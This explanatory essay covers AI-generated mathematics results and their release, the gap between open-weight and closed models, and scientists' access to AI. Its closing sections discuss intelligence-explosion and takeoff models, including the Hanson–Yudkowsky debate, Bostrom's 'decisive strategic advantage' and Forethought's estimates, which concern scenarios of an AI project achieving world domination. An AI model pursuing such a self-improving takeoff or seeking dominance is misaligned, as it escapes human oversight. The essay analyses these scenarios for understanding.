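Many mathematicians objected to how companies were using their subject. On 11 September, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which contains a declaration by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that companies were using problems as a benchmark in a way that harmed the subject.

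A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify for years until a student could learn them from a textbook. But the medallists said that companies often announced solutions in a rush, without isolating the new methods or citing the earlier work they drew on. They also warned that mass-producing true-or-false answers ever faster could stifle new ideas instead of inspiring them.

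The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but not everyone supported it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that mathematicians have changed their ideas of what counts as understanding before. They came to accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to fully absorb. Nguyen argued that people could work together to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

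### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the new model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, and that the company was working with an independent group to decide how to share such results. Mathematicians knew that solutions existed but could not read them. Anyone working on an open problem had to wonder whether OpenAI had already solved it.

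AGMAI, a group based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. If companies continue, the group wants them to release significant results as soon as possible and pay for efforts to understand those results, without directing the efforts.

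A week later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, by the count in Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. The company sorted them into 372 groups and reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems it attempted. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from giving a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average computing power at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the company sells to subscribers.

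For most of these results, access to the model mattered far more than money. A mathematician with access might have solved one of the problems in an afternoon. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly, but on 6 October the model was still internal. By the time outsiders could use it, the company would already have taken the credit for whatever it had solved.

The Association for Human Mathematics rejected the release the next day. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called the publication of so many files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The proofs would remain public during a boycott, though they might go unread for longer. But a boycott would hurt OpenAI, because it needs mathematicians to explain why its results matter.

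### Did OpenAI follow the advice?

OpenAI published three more discoveries on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The discoveries were a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus; a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in computer science; and a result on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. OpenAI said it had drawn on the advisory group's recommendations for this release. The table compares both releases with the main recommendations.

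| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Continued, arguing that these tests help it develop tools for scientists |
| Deposit results in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository on 6 October, with rules for revisions and citations, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the cost | On 6 October, published ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing power, and described the model only as an "internal frontier model" |
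| Put proofs into Lean or a similar language where possible | Did so for many proofs on 6 October and promised more |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems it attempted |
| Write readable papers that credit earlier ideas | On 6 October, promised better writing and citations in future releases |
| Pay for work on understanding, and let independent non-profits choose what to support | Promised to fund workshops and conferences, and on 26 October asked outside experts to organise groups to study the results |

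OpenAI best followed the recommendations that required little of it. Publishing statistics on attempts partly addresses another of Tao's complaints, that companies hide their failures and so nobody knows which problems are hard for AI. A full list of failures would be more useful because it would show students which problems they still have time to work on.

The second release fits the advice better than the first. OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked the outside experts, whom it called "shepherds", how to release the manuscripts. They recommended a different strategy for each of the three results. This gave the relevant communities a say they had lacked three weeks earlier, although OpenAI still chose the shepherds.

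OpenAI ignored the group's central request, that it stop using internal models on advanced problems. If it had complied, it could still have tested the model on problems that other people had solved but whose solutions were still unpublished. Mathematicians would have received the answers later, but they could have found many of them themselves once OpenAI released the model. The harm from that delay depends on how long release takes. Release took weeks for the August results, which were not urgent, but a few weeks might be too long to wait for a discovery that could save lives.

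### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls twice

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on variables that are each either true or false. Each condition involves at most three variables, and the task is to decide whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. Better methods reduce that factor, but the hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth.

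OpenAI published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October, and Anthropic published its own the next day. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI published. Outsiders could not use either company's system, but neither company could have kept the result from them for long by staying silent, because the other had found it too.

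This does not prove that the two companies always reach the same results at the same time. Rumours pass between them, as the Navier–Stokes episode shows, and a company that hears of a rival's success knows which problem to work on. Anthropic may also have sped up its publication once OpenAI's paper appeared.

The refutation has no direct practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility until the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which could not fit in any computer's memory. He also confirms that the Lean version states the intended result correctly, although for a somewhat slower algorithm than the one in OpenAI's paper.

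The theoretical effect was immediate. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis, or a stronger form of it, to argue that many other problems have no fast solution, and those arguments lost their support. A paper on finding the two points furthest apart in a set, one of the five that built on OpenAI's May result, had relied on the stronger form. An AI discovery had inspired that paper, and months later a second one removed one of its premises.

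Other researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Specialists had evidently found the idea and begun to rework it without either company's model. This is the best evidence from the autumn that people can quickly learn to use the ideas in a published AI proof, at least in a field with many experts who want to understand it.

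### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, and said he guided the approach until the model overtook him near the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Several independent checks followed, and the Lean community certified the proof the next day.

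At 40 lines to a page, the proof would fill about 425,000 pages. Five days later, on 25 November, a version less than 1/200 as long appeared, with 76,000 lines, or about 1,900 pages. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he confirmed both versions by computer.

The shorter version is much easier to study, but length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Someone could shorten a Lean proof by removing repetition and still not know why the theorem is true. A mathematician wants the few ideas that make the steps work, rather than every small step that a computer needs.

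### Does a proof without understanding add to shared knowledge?

People can use a theorem without following its proof, just as an engineer can use a formula without knowing how to derive it. Over more than a century, mathematicians had proved many results by assuming that the Riemann hypothesis is true. A sound proof of the hypothesis established those results too, regardless of who had read it, and anyone can now rely on the hypothesis.

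The methods in a proof are harder to share. Bloom and Sawin could reuse the idea behind the May result because mathematicians had already rewritten the proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a correct Euler proof by 22 August but were still trying to make it readable when they published it on 7 September. Anthropic posted its refutation with the level of human understanding labelled "some parts". Even Yuen, who knew his own problem as well as anyone, wrote that he would need time to digest OpenAI's proof.

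The time mathematicians need to understand these results is scarce. If one mathematician needed a month for each of the 372 groups in the 6 October release, the whole release would take 31 years. Several hundred willing experts could finish in a few weeks, but they would have to put aside their own research to explain a company's results, and they might get little credit for it. The advisory group's demand for funding is therefore sensible.

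Nguyen may be right that understanding will follow, but his examples differ from the AI proofs. People wrote the arguments that make up the classification of finite simple groups, so somebody understood each part when it was new. An AI can produce a proof without anyone understanding any of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" at OpenAI's offices in August, sees a chance that high-quality mathematical research will end and human expertise in the subject will disappear. The evidence from 2026 does not point that way yet, since mathematicians responded to the May and October results by producing more mathematics, but all of them had trained before AI could do this work.

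AI may also do much of the explaining. AGMAI notes that language models can already substantially improve the first draft of an AI proof, though perhaps not to the standard mathematicians expect. If the models get better at this, the shortage of expert time will matter less, and a student could ask a model to explain a proof at whatever level they need.

A proof that people cannot follow may still be useful to another AI system. OpenAI gave its Euler proof to the agents working on Navier–Stokes within hours or days of finding it, before anyone outside the company had seen it. The best models could presumably build on the October manuscripts and the Riemann proof in the same way. Mathematicians without such a model have the same files, but they have to wait for someone to explain them.

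## How far ahead are the leading AI systems, and who can use them for research?

Scientists outside the AI companies can either pay for access to a powerful closed model, whose weights stay private, or run a powerful open-weight model. The best closed models available to them are ahead of the best open ones, and the developers' internal models are further ahead. A scientist who relies on open models is therefore behind the leading companies' own staff by both gaps, and only the gap between released models is easy to measure.

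### Counting the days

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the lag between open and closed models with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since the public first had access to a closed model that scored at least as well.

On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

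A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew to 93 days even though Kimi hadn't become any worse. A small difference in score can also make the lag jump. If Kimi had scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1, Raschka would have had to count from a later closed model, and the lag would have been shorter.

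Earlier open models were also a few months behind when they came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. These figures show no clear trend.

### Why the estimates differ

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its own index. *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's findings, reports that these models trailed the leading ones by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The lag was longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, and on a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs, at about seven months.

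The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models' hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

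| Estimate | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | A mixture of skills | 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | A mixture of skills | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the difference arises because Epoch's cybersecurity figure, which is for GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, predates Moonshot's release of the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The choice of skill probably matters more. Developers work hardest on the tests they know people watch, so followers may catch up sooner on a popular index than on a specialised skill. Mozilla found that Kimi K3 led all models at building websites, but that another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, retrieved only 41% of the facts hidden in a very long text,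 compared with 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. That gap would matter more than any average score to a biologist who wants a model to read hundreds of papers at once.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159. The best closed models took from August 2025 to April 2026 to rise from the bottom of that range to the top. Some errors affect all models alike and cancel out when we compare them, but I would not give much weight to a one-month difference between two estimates.

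It is hard to tell from a lag in months what the weaker model cannot do. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that the closed model can do tasks about 1.74 times as long. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded at half of the tasks that take a person about 12 hours. At that ratio, an open model of the time would have succeeded at half of the tasks that take a person about seven hours. A scientist could have used either model for a job of an hour or two.

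Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because a developer that learns mostly by copying the leaders has less to copy as it gets closer to them.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these estimates count from the date the public can first use a closed model, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Outsiders can't test those models, so nobody has systematically measured the delay between reaching a score internally and releasing a model that matches it, and only a few cases are known.

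OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. The released version differed from the one shown in December. The wait for Astra, which produced the August 2026 mathematics results, was only a few weeks. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September was still internal a month later.

These cases suggest a gap of one to four months, but they may not be typical. We know about them because OpenAI wanted to show what an unreleased model could do. A company that keeps quiet about a model could hold it back for longer without anyone noticing, and a company in a hurry could release one as soon as it finishes safety tests.

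If the internal lead is one to four months, a scientist who pays for the best closed model is that far behind the staff of a leading company, and one who relies on Kimi K3.1 Pro is four to seven months behind. Moonshot's own researchers are probably closer to the frontier than Kimi's users are, because they can also use their models before release. The internal lead therefore matters more to universities than to rival AI companies.

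### How rivals catch up

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. One company jumps ahead with an advance, such as training models to reason at length before answering, and others then work out what it did and reproduce it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next.

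This is consistent with the steady lag of three or four months in the other estimates. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long it takes to copy a breakthrough, while Raschka and Epoch measure the lag behind the newest closed model. If rivals copy each breakthrough sooner but the next one also arrives sooner, they stay about as far behind as before.

Rivals can learn from published research and from one another's open weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1's weights and the method behind it, so other developers could start from a working example. Through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, rivals can also copy skills that no paper describes. They can begin only once they have access to that other model, which for most closed models means the day of release.

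Staff also carry knowledge between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic now makes the top model in Raschka's comparison. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

Better hardware and software make any given level of AI ability cheaper to use. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. Mozilla reports that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, halving roughly every seven or eight months.

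Many scientists benefit from this only because a few companies choose to publish their models' weights, and those companies could stop doing so. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, then the most powerful Qwen model, as available only through Alibaba's own service.

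Open weights also leave out much of what it takes to build a model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included a full account of the training data. A laboratory that downloads Kimi can use it, study it and adapt it to chemistry, but cannot repeat Moonshot's training. Closed developers reveal even less. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition as one reason.

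### Equal scores, unequal computing power

A follower can match a leader's earlier score with much less computing power than the leader used. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh of the computing power to train that GPT-5 did, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Moonshot probably needed less because of better methods, distillation, or both.

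But OpenAI can use better methods too. With eleven times the computing power, it could train a larger model with the same techniques, or try eleven ideas for every one that Moonshot can test. The score measures what a company's last model can do, and the company's computing power helps determine how many experiments it can run before the next one.

Companies own most of the world's AI computing power. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 large systems and found that companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The rest belonged mostly to governments and universities. About 75% of the performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, and its hardware was worth about $7 billion. The data cover only a minority of the world's AI chips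 and are more than a year and a half old, so the exact shares may have changed. However, I know of no evidence that universities' share has grown since then.

Computing power also determines how much research a group can do with a finished model. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. If it released that model, a mathematics department that could afford ten agents would have a thousandth of that capacity. Ten thousand agents would make fewer than a thousand times as many discoveries as ten, because many would try the same thing, but the difference could decide who solves a hard problem.

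#### Customers and their data

Open models also threaten the leading companies' lead by competing for the customers whose money helps pay for their computers. Cloutier and colleagues say that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that had raised Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year. If enough customers switch to cheaper models, the closed companies will have less to spend on the next generation, though investors can cover the difference for a while.

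Customers give AI companies information as well as money. Anthropic acknowledges that "data on real-world interactions with AI is concentrated in a handful of labs". A company that can see where its model fails for thousands of chemists knows what to improve, even if it never trains on their conversations. The developer of a model that chemists download and run on their own machines doesn't get this information. In spring 2026, Anthropic tried sharing some of its knowledge by letting three outside institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude, though it still controlled the data and the tool for searching them.

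### Free accounts for scientists

In July, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* that it would give 100,000 researchers free access to its best public models by the end of 2027. The company argued that the benefits of frontier AI should not be limited to a handful of firms and rich laboratories. But only researchers at selected universities with high research activity could apply, which excluded most of the institutions with the fewest resources.

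By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, which could have covered up to 65,000 people, including invited collaborators. It chose the first 10,000 by lottery. By November, the pilot had 20,000 researchers in 33 countries, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026).

OpenAI then doubled its target. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, published on 16 November, it promised free access for up to 200,000 researchers and offered 50,000 new grants, each covering one researcher and up to two collaborators. The grants went to eligible applicants in the order they applied, which is quick to administer but favours people who hear about the offer early and have time to apply right away.

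The new grants provide ChatGPT Plus, an ordinary $20-a-month subscription. If all 150,000 places were filled, they would cost $36 million a year at that price, though OpenAI's actual cost could be higher or lower. The computing for the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost about $6.5 million at public prices, enough to give 27,000 researchers Plus for a year. The July offer was more generous in that it included a Pro model and higher usage limits.

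The plan is part of OpenAI's commitment to spend more than $250 million on outside research through 2027. That is a large sum for science but a small one for AI, since the hardware in Colossus cost about 28 times as much. *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) describes a smaller Anthropic scheme that gives selected scientists free credits for using Claude.

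Free accounts are most valuable where $20 a month is a lot of money. A professor in Boston could already pay for Plus from a grant, while a doctoral student in Nairobi might not be able to. We can't say how much the plan has widened access without knowing who received the accounts and whether they were already subscribers. OpenAI can also end the plan, and a laboratory that has reorganised its work around the model would then have to pay whatever the company charged.

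A laboratory that runs an open model on its own computers avoids that dependence and keeps its unpublished ideas off an outside company's computers, but the equipment is expensive. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 1,100 gigabytes of memory, more than thirty times what the best home graphics cards have. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Laboratories can rent a larger machine or pay another company to run the model, but then their ideas are on an outside company's computers again.

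### What scientists do with the models they have

Liao and colleagues studied 1,819 scientists from OpenAI's pilot. These scientists used ChatGPT mostly for reading and writing, but about two-thirds had also used it to develop research ideas, which the study defined as sending at least three messages on the subject. They asked it to propose questions in about 23% of those messages. More often, they gave it a question or an idea of their own to work on.

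The company also surveyed 251 of the participants, who estimated that AI let them finish research tasks almost twice as fast and that coding would take nearly three times as long without it. About 45% said the time spent checking or correcting answers limited AI's value, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), which relays reporting by *Nature*.

In the same article, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the estimates because people are bad at judging their own productivity, and AI enthusiasts are even worse at it. The participants had all applied for free AI, so they were probably more enthusiastic about it than most scientists. OpenAI protected participants' privacy by having software classify the messages, so no person checked the classifications. All three researchers behind the study work for OpenAI or are paid by it.

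The most quoted result, that 98% of those surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery, is a forecast by people who like the product and does not show whether any discovery has come sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that the scientists had to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, then say when it would come with AI. About half expected it three to six years sooner.

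A larger study published in November, Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), analyses 207,049 research sessions, including 78,135 in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that scientists used Claude most in the fields and tasks where AI is already capable, and less on the work they considered most important for discovery. This fits what scientists told Google about experiments becoming the bottleneck.

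Together, the two studies suggest that a lag of three or four months makes very little difference to most scientists. An open model can summarise a paper or tidy a paragraph about as well as the newest closed one. The lag matters for tasks that have only just become possible, because a scientist with an older model cannot do them. Such tasks are a small share of use, but they may include the discoveries for which the first group to publish gets the credit.

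The researchers who use AI most also give it long tasks more often. OpenAI reports that among the heaviest 20% of users in each field, nearly 7% of requests were for tasks that would take a person four hours or more, compared with 3.5% among other researchers. Heavy use may teach people to delegate more, or people with bigger projects may use AI more to begin with.

### Unequal use between universities, fields and countries

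People with the same access to AI do not use it equally. In early 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists who work with numerical data. General AI use was fairly even across groups, but use of coding agents, which can carry out a whole analysis, was not. Men used them at more than double the rate of women, even within the same discipline and career stage, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more than twice as often*. Adoption also varied with university rank. Economists used coding agents most, at 39%.

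Anyone in the survey could have bought a coding agent, so price alone is unlikely to explain these differences. Skill, time to experiment and colleagues who already use the tools probably matter too, as they did for the scientists who tried to build the TEA laser. Anthropic is running an experiment that gives randomly chosen researchers access to Claude Code, which should show how much access alone changes what people produce.

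OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, which has more researchers than any other country. Scientists there can use Chinese models, including the best open-weight ones, so they may be only a few months behind. Poorer countries have a different problem, a shortage of scientists. Codreanu and colleagues found that use of Google's Gemini for science rises with the size of a country's scientific workforce, so free accounts will do little where there are few scientists to use them.

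### Researchers who leave for industry

Universities have been losing the people who know how to build AI systems. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that about 70% of new PhDs in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Industry also built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Higher pay is part of the reason researchers move to industry, but it is also almost the only place where they can train a frontier model.

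These departures can weaken the institutions people leave. Gofman and Jin, in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The professors' published papers were still available, so the students had probably lost teaching and contacts that the papers could not replace.

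Companies still publish research by the people they hire, and some of those people later return to universities or start rival companies. But while they are employed, the company decides what they work on and what they may publish. A university that loses its AI specialists is also less able to adapt an open-weight model to its own research, even when the weights are free.

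## Could automated AI research turn a short lead into a lasting one?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). The leading companies are only months ahead of their rivals. That lead matters little if AI improves at a steady pace and rivals keep learning from the leader, but it could matter a great deal if the leader's AI took over designing its own successor and the successor was even better at that work.

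In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three ways AI could drive an "intelligence explosion", a rapid increase in AI capabilities. It could improve AI software, design better chips or produce more chips. The software feedback loop matters most for a company's lead because one company could run it in private on computers it already has. The other two need factories and suppliers in several countries, so rivals would probably notice and might buy the same chips.

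### Hanson and Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about such a lead. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would eventually become good enough to improve its own design, then use the better design to improve itself further. He thought it could go from unremarkable to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours. He also expected this to happen in one project's AI while the rest of the world stayed roughly where it was.

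Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which makes tools for making tools. It keeps its best improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson thought the inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart's team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at making tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought the effort fell short because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

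Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop had been too weak because a better mouse helps an engineer only a little and doesn't improve the brain that does most of the engineering. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving its own ability to think.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of the theory. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap tends to be wide if earlier wins help a competitor win again or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrow if information leaks or competitors share standards. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own production. He put most weight on recursivity, while Hanson put more on leaks. Hanson pointed out that farming and industry had produced much smaller differences between competitors than the earliest innovations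 in the history of life, which he attributed mainly to leakier information.

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead of the others. He answered that knowledge crosses borders, so a country like China can grow quickly by importing what others have learned. He doubted that improvements to an AI would spread as easily.

### Which of their predictions held?

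In 2008, every AI project seemed to have its own design, and partly for that reason Yudkowsky thought that an improvement to one AI would be hard to transfer to another. Hanson expected designs to converge as the technology matured, and they did. Almost all the leading language models now use versions of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and a better way to train one model will often work on the others.

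Yudkowsky also expected clever algorithms to matter far more than computing power. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as capable as a person's. AI progress since then has relied on enormous increases in computing power, which fits Hanson's views much better.

Hanson did worse at predicting which kind of AI would succeed. He saw promise in Cyc, a database of hand-entered facts about the world, while Yudkowsky dismissed it. Hanson also thought computer copies of human brains were slightly more likely to come first, but they still seem a long way off.

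Hanson's correct predictions weaken the case for a local takeoff, because improvements can pass easily between systems of similar design if somebody reveals them. But a company that keeps a training method secret can get the advantage that Yudkowsky expected from incompatible designs, at least until the secret leaks. None of these predictions shows what would happen once AI does all the research itself.

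### Decisive advantage and gradual takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. Whether the first project gets one depends on how long the takeoff to superintelligence lasts compared with the project's lead. If the takeoff lasts a few days and the nearest rival is three months behind, the first project finishes before the second begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time.

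A lead can last without being decisive in this sense. A company might stay ahead in drug design for twenty years and still have to obey the law. Such a lead requires a much less extreme takeoff than the one Bostrom feared.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a more gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at research, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that already speeds up research and earns money. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His "slow" takeoff would still be faster than any past growth in world output. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

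Christiano thinks that when the leader first has an excellent AI researcher, its rivals will already have good ones, so the leader gains less from being first. But a gradual takeoff doesn't guarantee that rivals stay close. A company with slightly better AI in every year of a four-year takeoff could earn more each year and use the money to buy more chips.

### When does the feedback loop speed up?

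Economists describe the feedback loop with an equation much like Romer's. If A is the level of AI software and R is the effort that goes into researching it, then:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, normally below 1, accounts for duplicated work among researchers working at the same time. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. Romer's formula is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

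While people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies can hire. Once AI does it, better software means more or better researchers on the same computers, so R rises in proportion to A. The equation then becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of the software takes about 7% less time than the one before, so the eleventh doubling takes half as long as the first. If β is 0.7 instead, the eleventh takes twice as long as the first. AI would be doing all the research in both cases, so full automation is not enough to cause an explosion.

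### Forethought's estimates

Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that such an explosion is plausible. One objection is that training each new model takes months, however clever the researchers are. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so an AI could keep shortening them.

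In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated the size of such an explosion for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They start from the moment when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect software to improve only about 8 times as fast at first (range 2 to 32), because the company has no more computers for experiments than before.

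Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1, where r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles (λ divided by β in the equation above). Davidson and Houlden begin with a measurement of progress in computer vision and adjust it step by step.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Past gains in the efficiency of training computer vision models | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
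| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, for which easy improvements may be waiting | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is only just above 1, and every step after the first involves some guesswork. Without the second step, which doubles the estimate, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

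They also assume that software can improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before it reaches fundamental limits, and that r falls towards zero on the way. They ran thousands of simulations with different settings and estimated a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. Three years was roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. The simulations include no pauses to check that the AI is safe. They also leave out new computers, which would speed up progress further.

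With every setting at its median, the equations give about 24 doublings of software in the first year, compared with four a year recently. Most of this comes from the initial jump in speed. At its peak, the feedback loop speeds up progress by only a further 15% or so, and progress begins to slow after about seven doublings. So in the middle of Forethought's range, automation is more like a large one-off boost than a runaway process. The runaway cases come from the higher values of r.

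Other forecasters expect either more progress or less. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, implies about six years of progress in eight months, by Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

### Will the computers hold it back?

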